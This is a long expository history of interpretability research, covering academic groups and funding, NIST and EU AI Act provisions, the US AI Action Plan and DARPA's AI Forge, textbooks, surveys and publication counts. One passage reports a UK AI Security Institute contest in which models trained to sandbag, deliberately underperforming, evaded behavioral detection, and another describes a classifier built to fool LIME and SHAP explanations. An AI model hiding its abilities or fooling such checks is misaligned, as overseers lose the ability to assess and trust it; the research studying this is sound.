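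### University groups and philanthropic money

| University | People | Part in the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern | David Bau | NEMI organizer, speaker in Vienna |
| MIT | Max Tegmark | Organizer in Vienna and of NEMI |
| MIT | Antonio Torralba and Tamar Rott Shaham | Speaker and lead organizer for the 2025 vision workshop |
| Harvard | Martin Wattenberg and Andrew Lee | Organizers in San Diego |
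| Oxford | Philip Torr and Ashkan Khakzar | Organizers of the 2025 vision workshop |
| Tel Aviv | Mor Geva | Organizer in Vienna |
| Technion | Yonatan Belinkov | Editor of the 2025 BlackboxNLP proceedings |

Bau's group at Northeastern connects several of these efforts. One of his doctoral students, Rohit Gandikota, helped organize the vision workshop, and another Northeastern student, Andy Arditi, was on the San Diego committee. Bau also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service that lets researchers run experiments on large AI models.

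University groups have some ties to the companies. Wattenberg also works at Google DeepMind, and Geva was a visiting researcher at Google when she helped organize the Vienna workshop. These ties may give a university group ideas and computing power it would not otherwise have, but they make it harder to describe academia as an outside check on the companies.

Much of the early money came from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about catastrophic AI risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that these charities have distributed "millions" in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and they name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. They don't give a total or the size of any grant, so the figure is too vague to compare with DARPA's budget for its Explainable AI program.

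A field that depends on donors with one main concern can lose its funding if those donors change their minds. Saphra and Wiegreffe raised this possibility for mechanistic interpretability in 2024, noting that some people in the AI safety community already doubted that the field would reduce catastrophic risk. They expected that if this became the common view, some researchers would leave and some "generous resources" would disappear, while other researchers would continue out of scientific curiosity. Since then, start-ups such as Goodfire have added money from investors, whose support depends on commercial results instead.

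### No journal or conference of its own

By late 2026 mechanistic interpretability did not appear to have its own journal or a large stand-alone conference with formal proceedings. By contrast, explainable AI has had the World Conference since 2023, and NLP interpretability has BlackboxNLP's published volumes and a track at the main ACL conference. NEMI is a regional series, and the three main mechanistic interpretability workshops took place at larger conferences and were non-archival.

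Researchers can get comments on a paper at a non-archival workshop and still submit it to a leading conference, where publication does more for their careers. In 2024 the organizers accepted papers under review elsewhere, but refused any that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the call for the Seoul workshop, they also welcomed papers already accepted for the main ICML conference. The workshop's role had shifted from publishing new results toward bringing the community together.

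The lack of a separate journal does not necessarily mean that the field has low standing. Its papers get into the leading machine learning conferences, so it may have little need for its own journal. ICML also chose the subject for a tutorial in 2025, which suggests that the wider discipline is interested in it.

But the organizers have to compete for a place again each time, and ICML's chairs turned down more than four out of five proposals in 2026. More than a year passed between the first and second workshops. Like the earlier workshops on human interpretability, these have no published proceedings. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread is still the closest thing the field has to a journal.

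## Interpretability in government AI policy, 2023–2025

DARPA's Explainable AI program funded research but placed no requirements on anyone who built or used AI. After it ended in 2021, governments listed interpretability as a quality that AI systems should have, wrote it into law as a duty or a right, and funded research on it. Only the funding supports researchers directly. A law can create demand for their work by making companies responsible for explaining their systems, while a list of qualities mainly gives companies and agencies a shared vocabulary.

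### NIST's principles and risk framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, released draft principles of explainable AI in August 2020. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave the final version in September 2021. There are four conditions:

- the system supplies or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
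- the intended users can understand the explanation;
- the explanation correctly reflects how the system works or why it produced the output;
- the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough of its output.

Post-hoc methods can meet the condition on understanding more easily than the one on accuracy.

NIST relaxed the wording of its principles for explainable AI after a public consultation. According to National Law Review's *NIST Publishes Proposed Principles Explainable AI Systems*, the draft called for evidence or reasons "for all outputs". The final version allows the reasons to concern the system's general process instead. NIST's list of commenters includes an employee of the Army's Picatinny Arsenal and one from the software company Workday, but it is unclear who prompted the change. NIST also held a workshop inspired by the comments.

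On 26 January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. Researchers use the words in nearly the opposite way. The study of circuits is closer to what NIST calls explainability, while the aim of DARPA's Explainable AI program is closer to what it calls interpretability. David Broniatowski, who co-wrote NIST's four principles of explainable AI, probably influenced the distinction. He published a NIST report on the psychology of explainability and interpretability in April 2021.

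NIST's voluntary framework recommends that organizations explain, validate and document their models and interpret the outputs in context, but it doesn't prescribe a method or set a minimum standard. A company could follow this advice with a linear model and good documentation, so the framework creates little demand for new research.

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" in NIST's AI risk management framework came from the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. In the act, Congress told NIST to develop the framework and to define aspects of trustworthiness, including these two. At that time, only a small group of researchers was working on mechanistic interpretability.

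In March 2023 the British government included "appropriate transparency and explainability" among five principles that it wanted existing regulators to apply to AI. It did not at first create a new legal duty for them to do so. In the United States, the emphasis on explainability continued after the presidency changed in 2025. That July the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, but it did not object to explainability.

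### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets binding rules for companies. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must make the system transparent enough for deployers (the organizations that use it) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

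Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI. For example, if a bank refuses a loan because of an AI credit score, the applicant can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The refusal must significantly affect her, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right extends to areas such as hiring, education and migration, but not to critical infrastructure such as power supply. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

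The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed Article 13 of the EU AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus was in force by 29 July 2026, days before many of the Act's duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

| Provision | Systems | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
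| Article 13 | AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Most stand-alone uses | 2 August 2026 | Apparently unchanged |

Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an older scoring system for years.

It is uncertain when Article 86 begins to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the new dates apply to the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These include Article 13 but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and this suggests that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. However, the right covers only decisions that use a high-risk system, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that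 it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027, and a court may have to decide whether that is correct.

### Which research could satisfy the Act

A bank can meet some of the Act's requirements without any research. It can explain the system's role by saying whether an employee reviewed the score and how much the score counted. Explaining the main elements of the decision is harder if the score came from a complicated model. The bank usually did not build that model, so it depends on the information the provider supplied under Article 13.

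A court ruling on the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, suggests what kind of explanation might be enough. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit company's automated assessment had rated her credit as poor. She relied on the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the credit company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way she could understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

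A statement such as "with an income €3,000 higher, you would have passed" is a counterfactual explanation. A program can find one by changing the inputs until the model's answer changes, without looking inside the model. SHAP could also help explain the answer. The ruling concerned the GDPR, but judges may well read "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 of the AI Act in a similar way.

Mechanistic interpretability doesn't suit either article well, because a circuit diagram is of little use to loan applicants or bank employees. It could still help a provider check whether a simpler explanation is true, for example by finding out whether a credit model infers an applicant's ethnicity from her address. It might also be the only way to investigate a language model that sorts job applications, because such a model doesn't have a short list of meaningful inputs.

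The history of the two articles also suggests that they more likely came from policy and legal debates than from research at AI companies. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already had the core wording of Article 13, and the European Parliament added the right to an explanation in June 2023. Before the proposal, an expert group advising the Commission had made "explicability" a principle of trustworthy AI in 2019, and legal scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. This history doesn't show who chose the exact words.

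### Public money for studying the insides of models

In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, the service led by David Bau. Few universities have enough specialized chips to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Companies sell access to large models, but customers usually receive only the output and can't see or change the model's activations.

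The service keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment, such as an activation patching test, on an ordinary computer using free software called NNsight. The software sends the instructions to the shared machines, which carry them out as the model runs and return only the results the researcher requested. Because several people can use the same loaded copy, nobody has to pay for a private one. The service does not work with models whose weights are private, such as Claude.

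The grant also has the clearest origin among these measures. Bau's group proposed it to NSF, which chooses among researchers' proposals, so no politician had to ask for interpretability specifically.

Britain hired researchers to work inside government. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Joseph Bloom, who had worked on the TransformerLens software, leads its research on using a model's internals to detect problems such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Sandbagging could hide a dangerous skill from the institute's tests.

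In December 2025 the institute's researchers and outside colleagues published the results of a contest between two teams. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and the other tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that only observed behavior failed because the altered models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that used the models' internals were more promising but not dependable. The experiment was artificial, because people had trained the models to underperform, but it tested interpretability on a task a government might use it for.

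The institute also funds outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million with contributions from other governments, companies and charities. Interpretability is one of many eligible subjects, including game theory and cryptography, so the total does not show how much money went to interpretability.

### The US AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July 2025, has a short section on interpretability, control and robustness. The administration wrote that developers know in general how large language models work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes the models hard to predict, which is a problem in defense and other areas where lives are at stake. The section contains three recommendations:

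- DARPA should lead a technology development program with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST;
- the next national strategy for AI research should give priority to the three subjects;
- several agencies and universities should organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness and security.

DARPA again received the main role, eight years after its first program on explanation began. The concern about using AI in defense was similar, but the subjects now also included control (making sure a system does what people intend) and robustness (making it withstand attack).

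The plan sets priorities for federal agencies but is not a law and gave these recommendations no budget. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published the same day as the plan, that its value would depend on later executive orders and agency actions. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more enthusiastic and describes the section as a call for "major investment". That goes beyond the text, which names no sum. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months. A House subcommittee questioned Kratsios about the plan on 14 January 2026, partly to prepare for renewing the National AI Initiative Act, according to the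 House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

### AI Forge

DARPA, NSF and CAISI carried out the first recommendation through a joint program called AI Forge. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the resulting report, contains 15 research challenges, five of them on interpretability. DARPA (2026) asked universities on 1 June to describe what they could contribute, a little over ten months after the plan and within Kratsios's schedule.

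DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making "the behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans". The five challenges are:

- finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision, so that operators can predict how a system will behave under stress;
- tracing a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals;
- generating explanations automatically for different users and types of data, and continuously checking that they are true;
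- following an AI agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools well enough to reconstruct why it took a series of actions;
- judging scientific results from AI systems that know more than the human experts.

Mechanistic researchers would consider the first challenge part of their field. The work on automatic explanations continues a goal of the 2017–2021 program, although DARPA now says more explicitly that a fluent explanation can be false. The last challenge is mostly about evaluating research, and few people would have called that interpretability a few years earlier.

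AI Forge funds universities. In a letter titled *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, DARPA's program manager, Marge (2026), described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. DARPA's web page for the program, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses. NSF had planned for a nonprofit to open a forum that summer to run the funding.

According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the nonprofit, Riverside Research, collects short proposals, a council selects some for a "Pitch Day", and the winners get 12-month awards. New calls should follow about every six months. Each university may submit one proposal per round on a single challenge, so its interpretability researchers compete with colleagues who work on control or robustness. Teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source license.

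The rules for the first round put less emphasis on opening up the companies' models. Applicants estimate how much cloud computing or how many "model credits" they need. Credits normally buy use of a model through a company's interface, which would suit the challenge of tracing failures from outside but not research on internal mechanisms. Universities studying mechanisms may therefore have to use open models unless a company gives them more access.

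In late August 2026, GovSignals, which runs the forum's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. In October, DARPA's page still described the forum as something the program would establish, though the agency may not have updated it. More than a year after the plan, the government had organized a program, but there was no public sign that the program had funded any interpretability research.

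*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a release from the US Defense Department under its new name, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge. The figure appears in a list of joint interests with NSF, with no indication of how many years it covers. First-round projects were limited to $1.5 million each, excluding computing costs. Even if all $40 million went to projects of that size, it would pay for only about 26. If the three subjects shared the money equally, about nine of those would be interpretability projects.

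DARPA also started a related program, CLARA, in February 2026. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions by explicit logical rules. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA wants proofs with "strong logical explainability". CLARA's approach resembles the earlier program's strategy of building more structured models, but Daigle does not connect CLARA with the Action Plan. The plan's other two recommendations on interpretability do not appear to have led to a funded program of their own.

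### Where the Action Plan's section came from

The administration asked the public for advice in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 responses, including some from groups that later praised the section. In its response, ARI (2025) wanted powerful AI systems to be reliable and to "stay under human control", a broader goal that interpretability might help achieve. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the section and pointed to its own advice on the national research strategy. Neither fact shows that the drafters took the idea from these groups.

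The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the government invest in interpretability research, sign research agreements with interpretability experts, and favor interpretable AI when it buys systems. The Action Plan's section is similar to the first recommendation but does not include a purchasing preference for interpretable AI. The memo cites work from 2025, but without the memo's exact date it is impossible to tell whether the Action Plan's drafters could have used it.

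AI companies are the other obvious possible source of the section. Dario Amodei published "The Urgency of Interpretability" three months before the plan, and officials may have read it. But Anthropic's main recommendations to the administration in March were about matters such as security testing, chip exports and energy, rather than interpretability. Dean Ball, a White House adviser at the time and the plan's main staff author, is also a plausible source because of his interest in the subject. His newsletter, Hyperdimensional, later published a sympathetic commentary on Cammarata's essay about neurons. No known published draft or account by Ball settles who proposed the section.

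Companies' influence on AI Forge is easier to show, because DARPA writes that the workshop participants agreed on the challenges. DARPA also spoke to the people who wrote the plan. It does not list universities among the workshop participants, even though universities are supposed to do the research. DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect research without an immediate commercial payoff, so their role in choosing the subjects is a little odd. The companies may simply have identified problems they did not expect to work on themselves.

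### Whether the methods can do what policy asks

In 2022, Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued that laws requiring explanations rely on methods that cannot support them. A person who demands an explanation often disagrees with the organization that has to provide it. A bank that refused a loan, for example, would prefer an explanation that makes the refusal look fair. LIME, SHAP and similar methods can give different accounts of the same decision, depending on the method and its settings. Usually nobody can prove which account is correct, so the bank can choose the one it likes.

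An organization could also build a model to fool the explanation method, as Dylan Slack and colleagues, including LIME co-inventor Sameer Singh, showed in 2020. LIME and common versions of SHAP test a model on altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that detected the difference. It discriminated by race on real people's data but used an irrelevant variable on the altered inputs, so the explanations often attributed its decisions to the irrelevant variable. A regulator who saw only the explanations could have approved the classifier.

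Looking inside the model would make this trick harder, but mechanistic interpretability is not ready to replace other methods. Anthropic's circuit tracing did not satisfactorily explain most of the prompts its researchers tried. In 2026 DARPA wrote that "interpretability methods do not currently scale" and that automating explanations could create "a dangerous sense of over-trust". DARPA was trying to attract researchers to the subject, so its admission is unusually strong evidence for the sceptics.

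The inadequacy of current methods is a weaker objection to the Action Plan than to the AI Act. A research program is meant to improve inadequate methods, and if it fails, the government loses money and time. The Act's duties will apply on fixed dates even if the methods have not improved. However, the Act is less demanding than some of its critics and supporters suggest. The phrases "sufficiently transparent" and "main elements" leave room for interpretation, and neither of the articles that contain them requires an account of every step in a model. Bordt and colleagues also thought that other mechanisms could often serve the aims of these laws better than post-hoc explanations.

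For loans, the simplest answer may be the readable models that Rudin recommended. A bank can use a scorecard with a few meaningful variables and show the applicant where she lost points. An employer who sorts job applications with a large language model has no such scorecard, and would need to test the system's decisions, rely on imperfect explanations, or choose a simpler tool.

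## Textbooks, surveys and university courses

In 2017, people who had to explain a model's output, such as bank staff explaining a credit score, had no comprehensive guide to the explanation methods available and how they fail. Christoph Molnar, a statistician in clinical research, looked for one on his free days and found only scattered papers and blog posts, so he started writing *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

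### Molnar's online book

Christoph Molnar started writing *Interpretable Machine Learning* in 2017, according to *Books*, a page on his website. He created the book's public repository on 22 March that year, two days after Distill launched. He had decided against a doctorate because writing his master's thesis had made him miserable, but the book led him back to university. When Leanpub interviewed him in January 2019 for *Christoph Molnar, Author of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), the book was on sale and he was in the second year of a doctorate on the subject. He kept revising the book in public, and readers could propose corrections. The second edition came out in 2022, and Molnar announced the third, which has 364 pages, in *Mindful Modeler* on 13 March 2025.

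The book's main contribution was a standard set of methods, mostly for data in tables. Molnar begins with models that a person can read, such as decision trees, and then turns to methods that work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Some of these, such as LIME and Shapley values, explain single predictions, while others describe the model as a whole. In permutation feature importance, which is one of the latter, an analyst shuffles one column of the table, such as customers' incomes, and measures how much the model's errors grow.

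Shuffling can give misleading results when two inputs are related. If an analyst shuffles people's heights but not their weights, the table may contain someone two metres tall who weighs 30 kilograms, and the model's prediction for that person means little. Accumulated local effects plots mostly avoid this problem. The analyst takes only the people who are about 180 centimetres tall, calculates how much the model's prediction changes when their height is set to 179 and then to 181, repeats this at every height, and adds up the changes to get a curve for the effect of height. Molnar discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each method in this way, which helps readers of the book choose between them.

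Christoph Molnar's revisions to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* show the field's vocabulary becoming more standard. He first grouped the methods for existing models as model-agnostic, example-based or specific to deep learning, and later as local, global or specific to deep learning. For the third edition he changed chapter titles to names he considered more established, so "Pixel Attribution (Saliency Maps)" became "Saliency Maps". He also replaced a cancer data set, partly because he had coded the outcome the wrong way round, which reversed every interpretation of those examples. Such a mistake is hard to notice without medical knowledge.

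Molnar, who sells the book, writes that researchers have cited it thousands of times and that instructors use it in class. There is also some independent evidence of its popularity. In 2025 its GitHub repository had 4,858 stars (user bookmarks) and 1,073 copies. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's data science learning site recommends it to beginners and advanced practitioners.

O'Reilly's *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, a short guide for practitioners, also addressed this gap and was already in its second edition by October 2019. It has its own taxonomy and a chapter on testing.

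### The academic reference works, 2018–2020

Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada surveyed the literature for academics in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, published in September 2018. They sorted methods by whether the model is simple enough to understand directly, whether an explanation covers one prediction or the whole model, and whether the method works on any model or only on one type. They also listed four reasons for wanting an explanation: to justify a decision, to control a system, to improve it, or to discover something new. Only about 5% of the papers they reviewed dealt with evaluating explanations, so few of the methods had been tested.

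In September 2019 Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon, Andrea Vedaldi, Lars Kai Hansen and Klaus-Robert Müller published *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, a collection of 22 chapters by different authors. It did for neural networks roughly what Molnar had done for tables, and it also covered evaluation, applications and software. One of its standard methods is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the tag in the horse pictures. The method starts from the network's output score and passes it backwards. In the basic version, neuron $j$ receives

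$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{i} a_{i}w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the share of the score that has reached neuron $k$ in the next layer, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them. A neuron that supplied a third of the input to $k$ gets a third of $k$'s share. The process ends at the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score. A volume with many authors is less suitable for a beginner than a book with one, but it gave lecturers a single source for methods that had been spread over conference papers.

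The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, did the most to standardize the field's vocabulary. It first appeared online in October 2019 and in a journal in 2020. It separated transparent models from post-hoc explanations and adopted Lipton's three kinds of transparency. It divided post-hoc methods into six types: text, pictures, local explanations, examples, simplified models and measures of each input's relevance. It also defined explainability relative to an audience, as Ribeiro and colleagues had done for interpretability. The survey connected explanation with fairness, privacy and accountability under the heading of responsible AI, which was closer to the concerns of regulators than to those of Olah's group.

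### The reviews of mechanistic interpretability

Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves published *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* in April 2024, three months before the first public workshop in Vienna. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it as a comprehensive overview with a unified taxonomy. The paper collects the field's terms, such as feature, circuit and superposition, and separates methods that only observe a network, such as probing, from methods that change something inside it to measure the effect.

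*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2025, is organized around what researchers could not yet do. Sharkey and colleagues divided reverse-engineering a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. They found unsolved problems in all three steps. Newcomers could find research projects in the paper, but there was no settled method for it to teach them.

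Surveys of the field had multiplied by November 2026, when Barez and colleagues published theirs. They name eight earlier surveys that they build on, six of them from 2024 or later. These include a beginner's guide to language models and a survey of sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues add a common standard for testing claims and divide the field into six research orientations, which are research programs with their own goals and assumptions. The same method can serve several orientations.

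Two of the six are the pragmatic and ambitious programs that divided DeepMind's team from Leo Gao in late 2025. The other four are less familiar:

- Developmental interpretability studies how a network changes during training. Its researchers look for abrupt transitions, such as the sudden formation of induction heads, and for mathematical measures that mark them.
- Interpretability across time uses similar observations to predict and prevent bad behavior. For example, researchers can remove hazardous material from the training data, which makes the knowledge much harder to restore later.
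- Introspective interpretability trains a model to report on its own workings. Anyone can ask it a question, but it may invent a plausible answer, so researchers have to check its reports by other means.
- Automated interpretability gives the labeling and testing of features to AI systems. This makes large models manageable, but one systematic error can affect every label.

The earlier taxonomies of explainable AI sorted methods, whereas this one sorts researchers' aims. That may suit a field whose methods change quickly, but it makes the boundaries less firm. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a study of training can also be pragmatic or ambitious. The choice of six aims partly reflects who wrote the survey, which traces interpretability across time to papers led by Stella Biderman, a co-author, and cites Barez's own work for the automated program.

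### Two surveys side by side

Barredo Arrieta's survey and Barez's are both broad attempts to organize a field, written about seven years apart.

| | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What explains a model | Details or reasons that make its functioning clear to a particular audience | A causal account of the internal parts that produce a behavior |
| Main methods | Readable models, LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and other post-hoc methods | Sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery, activation patching, probing, steering |
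| Methods given less space | Recovering a network's algorithm from its weights | LIME, SHAP and saliency maps |
| How to test a claim | Users' satisfaction, mental models, performance and trust | Five tests, four on the model and one on people |

Surveys in each field classify the other field as a branch of their own. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc, model-specific approach within explainable AI. Barez and colleagues place the explainable AI methods LIME and SHAP under "input attribution", one of several families of interpretability methods. Both classifications are reasonable, and which field a student sees as the main one will depend largely on which survey they read first.

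The tests differ more than the methods. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods "through intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing". They want a claim about a mechanism to pass five checks:

- attribution faithfulness, which compares the importance a method gives to a component with the effect of actually changing that component;
- completeness, or how much of the behavior the account covers;
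- stability when researchers repeat the analysis with other random numbers, settings or wordings;
- causal validity;
- human interpretability.

Causal validity consists of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Suppose a model closes brackets correctly 90% of the time, and researchers claim that ten attention heads are responsible. When they disable those heads, accuracy falls to 18%, so the necessity score is $1-0.18/0.90=0.8$. When they disable everything except the ten heads, accuracy is 54%, so the sufficiency score is $0.54/0.90=0.6$. Disabling the heads lowers accuracy on an unrelated skill, such as spelling, by 8 points, compared with 72 points for brackets, so the specificity score is $72/(72+8)=0.9$. In this invented example, the heads matter a great deal for brackets and little for spelling, but they also depend on other parts of the network, which disabling the heads alone would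 not have shown.

The two literatures nearly agree on how to measure human interpretability. Barez and colleagues test how much an explanation improves people's accuracy at predicting what the model will do. DARPA's evaluators made the same comparison, which corresponds to the human-grounded level that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. But Barez and colleagues combine this check with four checks on the model, because people can fully understand an explanation that is wrong. Barredo Arrieta's measures came largely from psychology and would not reliably detect wrong explanations. The five checks require substantial resources, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for passing them are somewhat arbitrary.

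### Courses, open curricula and tutorials

Himabindu Lakkaraju taught one of the first university courses devoted to the subject, "Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning", at Harvard in autumn 2019. The graduate seminar was based on research papers and began with definitions such as Lipton's, before covering readable models and then post-hoc methods. By then Molnar's book and the volume edited by Samek and colleagues were available.

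David Bau's courses are the closest counterpart for the study of a network's internals. In early 2020, while a doctoral student at MIT, he helped teach a short course called "Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks", and by 2024 he was teaching a graduate course with the same title at Northeastern. It is hard to name a first university course in mechanistic interpretability, because the MIT course predates most work that people now call mechanistic and drew on saliency and visualization research as well as the study of single neurons.

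Most newcomers learned outside universities. MATS pairs them with mentors, and ARENA offers a free curriculum in AI safety engineering that Callum McDougall developed. ARENA also runs intensive programs in London, the second of them in 2023. Its interpretability chapter consists of programming exercises in which students build a small transformer, use TransformerLens to find its induction heads, and repeat published experiments on larger models. Students who finish can run an activation patching test, a skill they would not learn from reading a survey. Because the material is online, attendance in London understates its use, but nobody appears to have counted the people who work through it alone.

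Conference tutorials appeared soon after the first workshops in both fields. Kim and Doshi-Velez gave one at ICML in 2017, about a year after the first workshop on human interpretability. ICML held a tutorial on mechanistic interpretability for language models in 2025, about a year after the Vienna workshop. Researchers in NLP interpretability had already given a tutorial at the ACL's 2020 conference.

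Later tutorials introduced the methods to neighboring fields. The *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* was held on 29 March 2026 at ECIR, a European conference on information retrieval (the study of search systems). Catherine Chen of Brown University presented it, with Maria Heuss and Carsten Eickhoff as co-authors. After an introduction to the methods used on language models, participants designed and ran experiments in a coding session. The organizers described mechanistic interpretability as "largely unexplored" in their field and spent part of the tutorial on the few existing studies.

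### From first workshop to first textbook

| | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| First public workshop in the main series | June 2016 | July 2024 |
| Early broad review | September 2018 | April 2024 |
| First textbook or nearest equivalent | Molnar's book, on sale by January 2019 | Barez and colleagues' survey, November 2026 |
| Time from workshop to text | At most 2 years 7 months | About 2 years 4 months |

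The two intervals are similar, but comparing them makes mechanistic interpretability look better than it should. Its first public workshop came more than four years after "Zoom In", and by then beginners could already learn from Nanda's guide, ARENA and a review. In explainable AI, the teaching texts came after the first workshop, although Molnar started writing within nine months of it.

Mechanistic interpretability appears to have no textbook yet. The survey by Barez and colleagues comes closest. It runs to about 180 pages, with boxed definitions, a summary after most chapters and code notebooks that reproduce key findings. But it is a guide to research, with long strings of citations, and readers need to know some machine learning already.

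A textbook also needs material that will still be standard in a few years. Molnar added and reorganized chapters for eight years but kept his basic set of methods. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, went from breakthrough to low priority at DeepMind in less than two years. Barez and colleagues cover methods up to mid-2026 and treat superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that networks seldom use superposition.

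## Counting papers: how fast each literature grew

Several researchers have measured the growth of explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability by searching a database for a phrase and counting each year's results. In Web of Science, a subscription index of journals and conferences, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two papers from 2017 with the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" and 1,963 from 2024. They found 23 papers from 2024 with the phrase "mechanistic interpretability".

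### The published counts

*Security and Privacy in Explainable AI* (Matos, Lousã and Morais, 2025) has the longest yearly series of paper counts for explainable AI. In December 2025 they searched the Lens, an open database of scholarly work, for papers containing "explainable AI", "XAI", "interpretable machine learning" or "model interpretability" together with a term such as "security", "cybersecurity" or "privacy". They kept 8,099 papers. The yearly count starts at three in 2010 and is 15 in 2016. Although the search required a security or privacy term, it seems to have found many papers on explainable AI in general, since medical and general science journals published many of them and security was a minor theme in their keywords.

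For mechanistic interpretability, the best count comes from Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They collected 80,814 papers accepted for the main programs of five leading conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2017 to 2025, without using a search string. Software then assigned keywords to each paper based on its title and author-supplied keywords.

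| Year | Explainable AI, Lens | Explainable AI, Web of Science | Mechanistic interpretability, Web of Science | Mechanistic interpretability, five conferences | All papers, five conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 2 | – | – | 2,445 |
| 2018 | 73 | 22 | – | – | 3,614 |
| 2019 | 143 | – | – | – | 5,438 |
| 2020 | 323 | – | – | – | 6,389 |
| 2021 | 648 | – | – | – | 7,875 |
| 2022 | 939 | 934 | 3 | – | 8,733 |
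| 2023 | 995 | 1,274 | 9 | 13 | 12,121 |
| 2024 | 1,530 | 1,963 | 23 | 27 | 14,399 |
| 2025 | 3,367 | – | – | 100 | 19,800 |

A dash means the researchers gave no figure. The Web of Science counts for mechanistic interpretability are unreliable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's yearly figures add up to 35, but elsewhere they give the total number of results on 17 April 2025 as 24, and they do not explain the difference.

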